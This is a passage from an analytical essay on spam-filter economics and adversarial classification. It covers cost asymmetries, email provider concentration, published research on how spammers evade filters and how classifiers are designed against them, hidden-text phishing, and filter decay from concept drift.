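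The ratio compares the harm that spam does to others with what its senders and merchants take in. Economists use such ratios to compare activities that hurt bystanders. By the paper's figures, for instance, driving a mile does about 5 cents of harm and is worth about 60 cents. The ratio leaves out the cost of sending spam, so it does not compare the cost of detecting spam with the cost of generating it, and it would not change if sending became free. Free filters would lower it only from 101 to 68, because users would still have spam to delete.

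The ratio also excludes what filters save. Rao and Reiley estimate that without filters, people would receive 100 times as much spam and lose over $1 trillion worth of time. They do not take this number literally, since most people would give up email first. Gans concluded that $8 billion to $20 billion a year is the price of an email system that lets strangers write to each other, and wondered whether that was worth paying.

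### One filter for hundreds of millions of people

A fairer test of the asymmetry compares the $6.5 billion defenders spend on technology with what spammers spend. Spammers cannot spend more than they take in for long, so they spend at most about $200 million a year, and defenders spend more than 30 times as much. This seems to strongly support the claim that detection costs more than spamming.

But the total does not show what filtering has to cost. Divided among the 243.5 million internet users that Stop Junk Mail counted in the United States, it comes to about $27 per person a year. The cost of building and maintaining a filter is largely fixed, so a provider with more users pays less for each of them:

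yearly cost per user = cost of building and maintaining the filter / number of users + cost of checking one user's mail

Suppose a filter costs $30 million a year to build and maintain, plus 4 cents a year for each user whose mail it checks. A provider with 500 million users pays 10 cents per user, of which 6 cents is for building and maintaining the filter. A provider with a million users pays $30.04 per user and would do better to buy filtering from a company with many customers. Part of the $6.5 billion is therefore income for security companies, as Digitopoly points out.

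Gmail blocks ten million messages a minute, or about 1,750 a year for each of its 3 billion users. At that volume, the invented large provider's cost of 10 cents per user would be $57 per million blocked messages, well within the $3.30 to $500 that spammers paid to send a million. The small provider's cost of $30.04 per user would be about $17,000 per million. Both providers' costs are invented, so these figures are not evidence of what Google spends, but they show how much the balance between sending and filtering can depend on the provider's size.

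A larger provider has a bigger budget for defence, but evading its filter is also worth more to spammers. A disguise that gets past Gmail's filter can reach 3 billion people.

### Who runs the mailboxes

Yahoo, Microsoft and Google, the three largest webmail providers, increased their combined market share from 55% in 2006 to nearly 85% in 2012. Rao and Reiley attribute part of this concentration to economies of scale in spam prevention. Organisations that ran their own mail servers faced the same pressure. According to APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023), domain owners commonly used to run their own servers, but doing it well while dealing with spam, abuse and growing traffic was so hard that they paid somebody else to do it.

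*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Patringenaru) describes a University of California San Diego study that followed hundreds of thousands of domains from 2017 to 2021 and found that Google's and Microsoft's shares were still growing. Both shares have grown since. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) uses public records that show which server receives a domain's mail. Among the most popular domains, the share running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Google now receives mail for 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft for 16.8%, while the next named provider, the security company Proofpoint, has 1.9%.

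These shares depend heavily on what one counts. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covers 30 million zones, most of them small sites, and finds that Google, Microsoft and a large reseller of Microsoft's service together handle only about 26% of the domains that receive mail. A domain can have one mailbox or a hundred thousand, so neither count measures users. Publicare's *Which Email Accounts Do Germans Actually Use?* (2026) examined the addresses that online shoppers gave to stores. Gmail had 39.3% of them, ahead of the German services GMX with 15.2% and Web.de with 14.6%. None of these figures is comparable with the series that reached 85% in 2012, so they cannot show whether the webmail market has become more concentrated since then.

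Spam is only one reason to move to a large email provider. Google and Microsoft sell email together with office software, and many customers would have switched for the software alone.

Concentration affects who suffers from false positives. A filter has little evidence about a server that sends a few messages a day, and Berezin observes that new independent servers have trouble getting their mail accepted at scale. One reader, who runs two servers for family use, replied that Google usually marks their mail as spam. A filter with an error rate of 0.05% across all mail can still have a very high error rate for small senders like this one. This gives them another reason to join one of the big providers.

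### Evade, flood and share

The advantage of scale is partly a matter of information, because a provider with many mailboxes sees more attacks. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds a mathematical model of this for cybersecurity in general. An attacker and a defender each decide how much to invest in AI. The attacker can strike at several "surfaces", which for a company might be its email, its login page and its file storage. The chance that an attack on one surface succeeds is

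chance of success = q × h / [ q × h + (1 − q) × (1 + δ × d × s) ]

Here q is the chance before either side uses AI, and h is the factor by which the attacker's AI strengthens the attack. The defender's investment is d, and s stands for the signals, or evidence of attacks, that the defender can process. Each unit of defence has effectiveness δ, which shrinks as the attacker invests. Bono calls the lost share the adversarial discount.

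With q = 20%, d × s = 3, h = 1 and δ = 1, the attack succeeds 5.9% of the time. If the attacker's AI raises h to 1.5, that rises to 8.6%. If it also halves δ, a 50% discount on the defence, the success rate reaches 13.0%. More than half of the attacker's gain therefore comes from undermining the defence. That part of the gain would not exist if the defender had invested nothing, and at a given level of attack, each further unit of defence gives the attacker more to undermine. Under some restrictions on h and δ, the two sides still settle at a stable level of investment instead of escalating forever.

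Bono assumes that attackers direct their effort against whatever the defender does well. They work on evasion if the defender is good at detection, and if it is good at triage, which means deciding what deserves attention first, they flood it with more than it can handle. Both tactics lower δ, so the equations do not separate them, but the difference matters for a spam filter. In the invented mail stream above, a spammer who doubles the volume of spam gets 48,000 messages into inboxes instead of 24,000 without changing a word. Spam then makes up 19% of the inbox, and the provider cannot lower the threshold without losing more legitimate mail. However, flooding doubles the spammer's sending costs, while a good disguise works for any number of messages.

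The main result concerns what happens as the number of surfaces, N, grows. Bono defines an arms race ratio, the effect of a little more attack divided by the effect of a little more defence. Before either side has invested, it equals

ratio = α × N^ρ / [ δ₀ × s × (1 + γ × (N − 1)) ]

where α is the initial strength of the attacker's AI and δ₀ is the value of δ before the attacker invests. The exponent ρ describes how thinly the defender's attention spreads. At ρ = 1, a team that watches ten surfaces has a tenth of its capacity for each. The share of the evidence from one surface that helps on the others is γ, which runs from 0 (no sharing) to 1 (full sharing). With α = 1, δ₀ × s = 2 and ρ = 1, the ratio comes out as follows:

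| Surfaces | No sharing | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.9 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

When the ratio is above 1, an extra unit of attack does more than an extra unit of defence. If surfaces don't share what the defender has seen, each new surface weakens the defence of all the others. With full sharing, every surface benefits from all of that data, and the number of surfaces no longer affects the ratio. Each new surface still gives the attacker another place to try, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds rises as surfaces are added.

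The importance of sharing depends on the assumption about attention. At ρ = 0, where capacity grows in step with the number of surfaces, the ratio stays at 0.5 even without sharing. This may describe an automatic classifier, which can check a second stream of mail on more machines, better than it describes a team of analysts. The model's units are intensities of AI use, so a ratio below 1 does not mean that defence costs less than attack. Bono offers no measurements and treats sharing as a given quantity that costs nothing to produce.

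Sharing evidence is harder to arrange between organisations. Bono argues, outside the formal model, that companies spend too much on private defences, which partly divert attackers to other targets. He also argues that they spend too little on pooling evidence, because each company pays for its own contribution while everyone benefits. A provider with billions of mailboxes avoids much of this problem, because reports from one customer can protect the others without any agreement between them. But the model leaves out false positives, since its defender loses money only through successful attacks and spending on defence. If shared evidence is wrong, a legitimate sender's mail goes to the junk folder for everyone whose filter relies on it.

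## The cheapest change that gets a message past a filter

The invented pill advertisement scores 5.0, 3.0 points above its filter's threshold, and a spammer can remove those points in many ways. Dalvi and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem in which the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that lowers the score enough to pass the filter.

Much of the cost is lost sales. Suppose the spammer has these options:

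| Change | Points off the score | Responses lost |
|---|---|---|
| Add "attached" | 1.2 | 2% |
| Add "meeting" | 1.0 | 2% |
| Add "thanks" | 0.9 | 2% |
| Write "affordable" instead of "cheap" | 1.1 | 5% |
| Leave out "pills" | 3.0 | 60% |

Leaving out "pills" would be enough, but few people order from an advertisement that does not name its product. No two of the other changes together lower the score by the 3.0 points needed. The spammer loses the fewest buyers by adding all three words, which lowers the score by 3.1, to 1.9. If each word puts off 2% of the remaining buyers, the advertisement keeps 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%, of its responses.

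In the hypothetical campaign of 100 million messages, evasion was worth $9,000. At an inbox rate of 5%, losing 6% of sales costs about $590, so evasion is still very profitable. The spammer could add up to 59 words before income fell below the $3,000 cost of the mailing.

In general form, the spammer's problem is

lowest cost = the smallest total cost of any set of changes that takes off at least (score − threshold) points

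and the spammer disguises the message only if

lowest cost < value of evasion for that message

Finding the cheapest set of changes is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable goods into a bag of limited size. Solving it exactly can take very long when there are many options. Dalvi and colleagues therefore round the weights to whole steps and build the answer word by word. Their program finds the cheapest way to lower the message's score by one step, two steps and so on using only the first word, then using the first two, until it has considered every word. In their experiments this usually took less than five milliseconds per message.

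They also give a quick test for messages not worth disguising. If every change costs at least one unit, delivery is worth 20 units and no change lowers the score by more than 1.2 points, then a spammer gains nothing by disguising a message more than 24 points above the threshold. Spammers therefore disguise only messages that were already fairly close to passing.

### From 94 missed messages to 481

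Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages from a mailing list for linguists. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on unaltered mail, then had a program modify the spam to get past it. Each added word took one point off the program's score and delivery added 20, so the program could add up to 20 words to a message. In another version of the test, it could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

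The next table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each classifier missed. The penalty is the harm of one false positive divided by the harm of one missed spam message.

| Spammer's method and type of classifier | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise, naive Bayes | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Added words, naive Bayes | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Added words, adversary-aware | 93 | 123 | 164 |
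| Synonyms, naive Bayes | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Synonyms, adversary-aware | 164 | 196 | 229 |

Even when spam was not disguised, the share missed rose from 20% to 34% as the penalty grew from 10 to 1,000. The higher penalty raises the threshold by about 4.5 points, so a spammer has about 4.5 fewer points to remove. Once the program could add words, every spam message got through regardless of the penalty.

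Synonyms gave the spammer fewer options, and naive Bayes still caught 73 messages at the lowest penalty. The adversary-aware classifier, which assumes that spammers respond to a filter in their own interest, nearly undid the effect of added words but missed 164 messages disguised with synonyms. This is probably because synonyms replace the words that mark a message as spam, which remain when the spammer only adds words.

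### Reasoning back to the original message

The adversary-aware classifier differs from naive Bayes in how it estimates the chance that a spammer would send a given message. Naive Bayes takes this from the words as they stand. Dalvi and colleagues instead add up the chances of all the originals that a spammer would have turned into this message:

chance that a spammer sends a message = the sum of the chances of every original whose cheapest disguise is that message

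The sum includes the message itself if the spammer would have had no reason to change it.

When a spammer adds "attached", "meeting" and "thanks" to the pill advertisement, naive Bayes treats the words as evidence that the message is legitimate and divides the odds of spam by 22. But if spammers can only add words, they will turn the bare advertisement into exactly this version, along with any version that already contained one or two of the words. Every spam message with this sales pitch therefore ends up with all three. If one legitimate message in 500 also contains all three, the words multiply the odds of spam by 500 instead of dividing them by 22, and the score rises from 5.0 to 11.2.

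Oddly, the same reasoning also reduced false positives. Naive Bayes wrongly blocked one or two legitimate messages in each test, while the adversary-aware classifier wrongly blocked any in only one test. In the model, spammers never send a blatant advertisement undisguised if a small change would get it past the filter, so a blatant message without a disguise counts as legitimate. Taken literally, the formula would let through the original pill advertisement with its score of 5.0, so a spammer who found out about the new classifier could get past it by sending the advertisement unchanged.

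This shows that the outcome depends heavily on what each side knows. In the model, the spammer knows every weight but believes that the filter still uses ordinary naive Bayes. The filter's designer knows what each change costs the spammer and what delivery is worth. The training data must also be free of disguised spam, because the calculation starts from how often each original message occurs. Dalvi and colleagues concede that neither side is likely to have complete information, but they expect each to be able to make a rough guess. Their simulated spammer used exactly the strategy the classifier was designed to counter, so 93 missed messages is a best case for a single round. They also simulated further rounds, in which the spammer responds to the new classifier.

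In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues guess the spammer's costs instead of assuming they are known. Their program simulates 1,000 spammers with different costs and gains and computes the best disguise for each. If 300 of them would turn an original message into the one that arrived, that original gets a weight of 30%.

They tested this on a collection of 4,601 emails, recording only whether each of 54 words was present and allowing the spammer to add at most one word. The classifier stayed more than 90% accurate under attack, better than naive Bayes had done on undisguised mail. It did worse as the guesses about the spammer became less precise. Even the imprecise guesses were centred on the simulated spammer's true costs and gains, and a real designer cannot count on that.

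### Learning a filter by testing it

Real spammers do not know the filter's weights, but they can open an account with the provider, send it test messages and see which ones arrive. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) analyzes how many such tests a spammer needs to find a cheap change that gets a message past the filter.

Their method starts with the advertisement, which the filter blocks, and some legitimate message that it delivers. The legitimate message is in effect a very expensive disguise, since it replaces the whole sales pitch. The spammer then makes it cheaper:

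1. Undo one change at a time, moving back towards the advertisement, and keep each step that still gets the message delivered.
2. When no single change can go, try to replace two of the remaining changes with one new change.
3. Repeat both steps until neither works.

Lowd and Meek proved that if every change counts equally, the result has at most twice as many changes as the smallest possible disguise. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most effective change would have to take off more points than the two weakest changes in the spammer's version combined, so the second step would have found it. The spammer needs only one message that passes with few changes and doesn't have to learn the whole filter. Even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the outcome may take an impractical number of tests.

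The researchers trained filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Against naive Bayes, a simulated spammer with a dictionary of 23,000 words typically had to change 23 words and send 261,000 test messages. With only the 1,000 most common words, the spammer typically had to change 34 words but send only 25,000 test messages. The disguises never changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words needed. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes, the search could not start because the spammer found no single word in the message body that changed the filter's decision.

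A spammer with many advertisements to send would rather have a reusable list of innocent words. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words from such a list it takes to get half of the blocked spam past a filter. They attacked naive Bayes and a maximum entropy classifier. Both add up weights, but the maximum entropy classifier sets its weights jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

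| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes it worse | Makes it worse | None |
| Most common words on Usenet | 898 | 845 | None |
| Common in ordinary text, rare in spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,000 to 4,300 |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 62,000 to 69,000 |

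Adding random words backfired because so much spam already contained them that they had become a sign of spam. Choosing words by comparing news articles or Usenet posts with a public archive of spam worked much better, and a spammer can do this without sending anything to the filter.

The maximum entropy classifier missed 31% less undisguised spam than naive Bayes, but a spammer who could test it needed only a third as many words to get a message past it. It relies more heavily on a few very telling words, which are the ones a spammer wants to find. Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights and found that attacks on it needed 60% to 100% more words, but they expected that shrinking the weights further would make the filter less accurate on ordinary spam. The classifier with the best test results can therefore be easier to evade.

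### What it is worth to withhold feedback

At 2010 forum prices, sending 62,000 test messages would have cost between $6 and $31, though the spammer would also have had to run accounts and check what arrived. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 tests reasonable for getting 10 million messages delivered, whereas even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. A small provider's users have some protection because few spammers will study its filter, unless it runs software that anyone can download, such as SpamAssassin.

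A provider cannot hide its decisions completely, since a spammer with an account can see what lands in the inbox. Lowd and Meek doubt that deliberately misclassifying some messages would help much, because a spammer can repeat each test and average the results. If the filter gave wrong answers only for messages close to the threshold, the spammer could infer from the inconsistency that the threshold was near. Both methods would also misfile some legitimate mail.

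Making it harder for spammers to test messages against the filter can still help if added words reduce their sales. In the invented campaign, each added word loses 2% of responses. A spammer with feedback can get past the filter with 29 words, which leave 56% of the sales, and at an inbox rate of 5% the mailing makes a profit of about $2,600. A spammer without feedback needs 112 words, which leave only 10% of the sales, and the same mailing loses nearly $2,000.

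### Choosing a filter with the response in mind

Dalvi and colleagues designed their classifier to beat spammers who were responding to an earlier one. A designer can instead plan for how spammers will respond to the new one. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a choice and the other responds. According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), Brückner and Scheffer were among the first to model classification this way, in 2011, and spam filtering was their motivation.

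*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to anyone who wants a favourable decision. In its example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, so it selects students by the number of books at home. Parents respond by buying books they will never read.

Suppose the school wants households that own at least 100 books, a book costs $5, and a place at the school is worth $200 to the parents. Parents will buy up to 39 books, because a 40th would bring the bill to $200. If the school requires 100 books, a household that started with 61 can get in. The school's best reply is to require 139, because only households that started with at least 100 will then find it worthwhile to buy the rest. The school selects the right students again, but some of their parents have to buy useless books.

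This solution works for what Hardt and colleagues call separable costs, where the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the changed message and a value for the original. The best classifier is then a threshold, which a computer can learn efficiently. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier can be computationally intractable.

Moving the threshold works less well for email, because legitimate senders rarely adjust their messages to suit a filter. Suppose spammers can profitably lower a message's score by at most 3.1 points. Lowering the threshold from 2.0 to −1.1 would again stop every spam message that scored above 2.0 before it was disguised, but it would also create false positives, such as the invented pharmacy's message, which scores 1.5. Unlike the parents with 100 books, the pharmacy does not know that it now has to do something extra.

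A better option is to rely on features that spammers cannot change without losing money. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. They set the cost of each change by how much revenue it would lose the spammer. Removing a web address or telephone number had a high cost, because the advertisement may be pointless without it, while writing a longer review had a low cost. The resulting classifier did better than a standard one even when spammers made only small changes and the assumed costs were partly wrong. The experiment simulated the spammers' responses, as did the work by Dalvi and by Lowd and Meek.

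Hardt and colleagues designed their classifier to work even when it is public. They argue that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can learn from the decisions they see. Later papers assume that one side knows less. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), the people being judged have to estimate an unpublished classifier from examples, much as a spammer does with test accounts. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the designer does not know what the other side wants, and so cannot calculate the best classifier in advance and has to learn from how people respond over many rounds.

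In *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025) trained a spam classifier with a more cautious Stackelberg model, in which a spammer with several equally good disguises uses the one that hurts the filter most. They trained it on each of four public email collections in turn and tested it on all four. Compared with standard training, one version raised average accuracy by 4 to 18 percentage points, depending on the training collection.

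The largest gain came from training on Ling-Spam, where average accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. With another collection, however, accuracy on mail from the same source fell from 97.7% to 93.7%. These tests are a useful measure of how well a filter handles unfamiliar mail, but none of the test messages came from spammers trying to evade this particular classifier.

### Why ignoring rare words helps evaders

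Designers often simplify a classifier by dropping words that contribute little to its accuracy. This makes it faster and keeps it from learning accidental patterns in the training data. Li and Vorobeychik found in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* that the practice also makes the classifier easier for spammers to evade.

Suppose the invented filter keeps "pills" as a feature but drops "tablets" because spammers rarely used it. A spammer who switches to "tablets" lowers the message's score by 3.0 points, and readers understand the advertisement just as well. Li and Vorobeychik give the example of "money" and "cash", and misspellings such as "claerance" work the same way. Lowd and Meek had counted each changed word as a separate cost. If spammers can swap in equivalent words, the disguise becomes much cheaper, and evasion is profitable for more spam.

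The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on Enron email, using between 5 and 1,000 words, then simulated spammers' attacks on each one. The number of words that gave the fewest errors tended to be higher under attack than on ordinary test mail. A designer who looks only at ordinary test results will therefore tend to use too few words.

One of Li and Vorobeychik's remedies treats equivalent words, such as "pills", "tablets" and "pi11s", as a single feature. This often beat earlier Stackelberg classifiers on the Enron mail but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. Their other remedy was a Stackelberg model with many spammers, each with a preferred message and a limited budget for tests and changes. It made fewer errors under attack than every alternative they tried. The more tests the simulated spammers could run, the more words the best classifier used.

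### Text that the recipient never sees

All these models assume that a disguise costs the spammer something. That cost nearly disappears when the recipient cannot see the added words. An email can hide text by setting its font size to zero or placing it outside the visible area, and a filter that reads the message's source code will still count it. If the spammer hides the list of 112 innocent words that ruined the invented campaign when readers could see it, the list no longer reduces sales. The spammer then doesn't need test messages to keep the list short, so withholding feedback is much less useful.

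In July 2026 Barracuda, a company that sells email security, reported more than a million phishing emails of this type since April. The emails promised expiring reward points or gift cards from shops. Behind the visible message they hid stories, conversations or project notes full of words like "puppy", "training" and "book". Language models can now produce endless variations of this hidden text. Some emails also inserted invisible text in the middle of a word, so that a program searching the source code for "Your password expired" would not find the phrase even though the reader saw it.

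The figure is a vendor's count of the attacks it detected, so it does not measure how many such emails got past filters, at Barracuda or anywhere else. A million messages is also a small number for email, since Gmail blocks about that many every six seconds. The report does show that spammers still use a method from the early 2000s at scale, and they would have little reason to if it never worked.

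In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the source code of 386 phishing emails from 2024 with what a recipient would see. French users had reported the emails to Signal Spam, an organisation that collects such complaints. Of these emails, 15.3% contained hidden text that made sense, such as news articles or passages from Wikipedia, and 15.1% contained long strings of random characters. An email can include both a formatted and a plain-text version, and another 21% put the phishing message in the formatted version and something harmless in the plain-text one, in case a filter read only that. Because people mostly report mail they have noticed, the sample probably contains a higher proportion of successful disguises than phishing as a whole.

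Barracuda recommends analysing what the user sees and comparing it with the source code. One of its analysts told eSecurity Planet that defences should identify hidden text and "focus on the message the recipient sees" (Underhill, 2026, *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*). If the filter ignores invisible words, the pill advertisement scores 5.0 again. The spammer then has to put the innocent words where buyers will read them, and each one again reduces sales.

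Hidden text can also count against a message. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, finds it far more often in spam and other malicious mail than in legitimate mail. If it were 20 times as common in spam, it would add 3.0 points to the score, cancelling most of the reduction from "attached", "meeting" and "thanks". But the group's *Too salty to handle* also discusses concealed content in legitimate messages, so a filter that blocked every email with hidden text would produce false positives.

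Working out what a recipient will see takes more effort than reading the source code. The emails Barracuda examined combined several ways of hiding the same text, so that it stayed invisible even if a security tool undid one of them. For example, they shrank the visible area to nothing and moved the text almost 10,000 pixels to the left of the screen.

Pictures are a bigger problem because they leave a word-based classifier with almost nothing to score. The main message was an image in 47% of the emails that Dalmiere and colleagues studied, and SpamAssassin, as they configured it, tended to give lower spam scores to those whose message was an image. To judge such an email by what the recipient sees, a filter has to recognise the text in the picture, and doing that for every incoming image takes a lot of computing power.

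## Why retraining restores a filter only for a time

When a disguise starts getting through, the provider can retrain its classifier on mail that contains it. If spammers have been adding "attached", "meeting" and "thanks" to their advertisements, these words will appear in many of the spam messages in the new training data, and retraining will raise their weights. The spammers then look for other words. How long the repair lasts depends on how easily they can find new ones and how soon the provider notices.

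### Two kinds of drift

Mail changes for many reasons that have nothing to do with filters. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, distinguish changes in how common a feature is from changes in what it indicates. "Gift" becomes more common in all mail before Christmas, while a word that used to indicate legitimate mail may come to indicate spam. Either kind of change can happen with or without a filter. A filter causes a change if it would not have happened had the filter's weights been different. When spammers change their mail because of the filter, each retraining gives them a reason to change it again.

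Dalvi and colleagues ran a test that separates the two effects. They trained classifiers on Ling-Spam and used them to sort 1,431 emails from another collection, whose legitimate messages were about conferences and jobs. These classifiers did only marginally worse than ones trained on that second collection. Yet adding words to the spam in Ling-Spam had got every message past naive Bayes. Changing collections was a mild test, since the linguists in Ling-Spam also announce conferences and jobs, but the difference is still very large.

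### What an hour's delay is worth

Suppose a spammer sends a million messages an hour, and a new variant of the advertisement raises the inbox rate from 0.5% to 5%. This puts 45,000 more messages an hour into inboxes. At $0.002 per inbox message, as in the invented campaign, the variant earns an extra $90 an hour until the filter stops it:

value of a variant = messages per hour × increase in d × r × m × hours until the filter stops it

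A variant earns $90 an hour until the filter responds, so a spammer who pays $200 for each new variant makes $340 if the filter takes six hours and loses $110 if it takes one. Faster retraining therefore lowers the most a spammer can spend on a variant without losing money, even if the classifier gets no better at recognising new variants.

The same formula tells a provider how fast it has to be:

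| Cost of a new variant | The variant loses money if the filter responds within |
|---|---|
| $540 | 6 hours |
| $200 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| $31 | 21 minutes |
| $6 | 4 minutes |

The two lowest costs are what Lowd and Meek's 62,000 test messages would have cost in 2010, excluding the spammer's time and the test accounts. Still, once software automates most of the work, a provider would have to respond within minutes to make new variants unprofitable.

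Spammers can also make up for a shorter delay by sending faster. A customer who rented Cutwail at full capacity could send about 4.2 million messages an hour, and at that rate would earn $375 from the variant in its first hour. But a burst is easier to notice and uses up machines that are not yet blacklisted.

Some of the delay is hard to remove because a provider that relies on users' reports has to wait until people open their mail, and most of them never report anything. At Yahoo, only 6% of users ever marked a message as spam. A filter that acts on the first few reports will respond sooner, but it will also learn more from mistaken or dishonest ones.

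### Why abandoned words become useful again

Dalvi and colleagues also simulated repeated rounds in which the spammer and the filter responded to each other. After each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes classifier on the filter's decisions and used it to choose new words to add. The filter then adapted to the new disguise. This adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its average performance never stabilized and kept alternating between two values.

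An example with two words shows why retraining restores a filter only for a time. Suppose "meeting" occurs in 8% of legitimate mail and 3% of spam, and "agenda" in 4% of legitimate mail and 2% of spam. In each round, spammers add the word with the lower weight to half of their messages, and the provider retrains the filter only on that round's mail.

| Spam in the latest training data | Weight of "meeting" | Weight of "agenda" | Word that spammers add next |
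|---|---|---|---|
| No added words | −1.0 | −0.7 | meeting |
| Half contains an added "meeting" | +1.9 | −0.7 | agenda |
| Half contains an added "agenda" | −1.0 | +2.5 | meeting |
| Half contains an added "meeting" | +1.9 | −0.7 | agenda |

Once spammers adopt "meeting", it becomes a sign of spam, so they drop it. The next batch of spam rarely contains it, and the classifier again treats it as a sign of legitimate mail.

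A provider can break this cycle by keeping older mail. If it trains on the spam of the second and third rows together, "meeting" has a weight of +1.2 and "agenda" +1.9, so the spammers need a third word. Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, ran a simulation that supports this. A spammer who knew all the weights altered one batch of mail after another, and the classifier retrained after each batch. When the spammer added words, classifiers trained on all the batches did much better than those trained only on the latest one. Part of the advantage may come from having more training data.

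Keeping old mail also slows the response to a new trick. If the spam with the added "agenda" makes up only 1% of a large archive, training on the whole archive raises the word's weight from −0.7 to −0.3, and the disguise still works. The provider has to emphasize recent mail enough to catch new tricks, but not so much that the filter starts missing old ones.

### Twelve years of spam and six versions of SpamAssassin

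Real spam shows signs of the same pattern. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that arrived at bait addresses between 1998 and 2010. They used only the rules about a message's content and format, so the experiment measures the effect of updating rules, not of retraining a classifier.

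The rules introduced in each version matched less and less spam after its release, except those in the 2009 version, which was perhaps too recent for spammers to have reacted. Version 3.2.0, from January 2007, matched more rules than any other version on over 65% of the spam from 2006 but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice when a filter detects a trick and stop relying on it. The timing fits, but it would look similar if spammers had ignored SpamAssassin. Developers write rules for the spam they have just seen, and campaigns also end for other reasons. The history of single tricks is more telling, because some nearly vanished while others spread:

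| Feature of the message | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid message number in the style of Microsoft Outlook | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer introduces itself with a string of numbers | 2% | 9% |

A spammer can stop writing in capitals without losing anything. Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* formally defined tricks that die out and tricks that persist, and applied the definitions to 169,274 messages from five years. Of the ten features that Guerra and colleagues list as persistent, five concern how the sending computer introduces itself to the mail server. Botnets spread during the years Guerra and colleagues studied, which may have made such features more common regardless of the filter rules.

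The researchers also sorted the messages into four groups according to which versions recognised them. From each group's size and detection rates, one can estimate that the 2002 version caught roughly 30% of the whole archive, the 2005 version 44%, the 2007 version 80% and the 2009 version 87%. The later versions had the benefit of hindsight, and part of their improvement could also have come with more false positives, which can't be measured here because the archive contains no legitimate mail.

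New versions sometimes detected old spam less well than earlier ones. In a group that made up 11% of the archive, the 2007 version recognised a third of the messages and the 2009 version none. The share of spam that the 2007 version detected best rose again in 2010, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had gone back to tricks the newer version no longer caught well, as one would expect from Dalvi's simulation. Guerra and colleagues suggest running old and new filters together, which has the same purpose as keeping old mail in the training data.

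Regular updates can keep a filter about as good as it was. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, followed spam and the filter for two years and found that the filter's effectiveness had not changed substantially. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalls that most filter authors had believed Bayesian filters would fight spam for them, and complains that machine learning had instead "degenerated" into a game of cat and mouse.

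### Old classifiers and new mail

A more direct way to measure decay is to train a classifier on one year's data and test it on later years. Fernando and Komninos did this with web addresses from phishing and legitimate sites, using about 10,000 from each dataset. The next table shows the share of phishing addresses detected by one of their classifiers, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

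| Training data | Tested on the same year | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | 56.2% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| 2019 | 83.1% | n/a | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 2021 | 78.4% | n/a | n/a | 68.9% |

The classifier trained on 2016 data also mistook more legitimate addresses for phishing as time passed. Its false positive rate was 10.8% on 2016 data and between 19% and 33% on later data. Training on newer data helped, but detection still fell by about ten percentage points within three years. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that detectors of malware-generated domain names also degrade within a year or two of retraining.

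Some of this loss may have occurred because the data came from different repositories, which may collect addresses in different ways. The classifier from 2016 did better on data from 2021 than on data from 2019, which is odd if age alone caused the loss. The study also covers only web addresses, which a phisher can replace more easily than the wording of a persuasive message.

Message text seems to age more slowly. Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026), in *AURA*, built a filter that first checks the links in an email and passes the email to a small language model if the links are missing or inconclusive. They trained the language model mostly on mail from 2005 to 2010 and on artificial messages, then tested the filter on phishing and spam that bait addresses received between 2015 and 2025. The filter's F1 score, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that are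 spam, was 98.6% on held-out mail from the training collections, 95.0% on the later phishing and 94.4% on the later spam.

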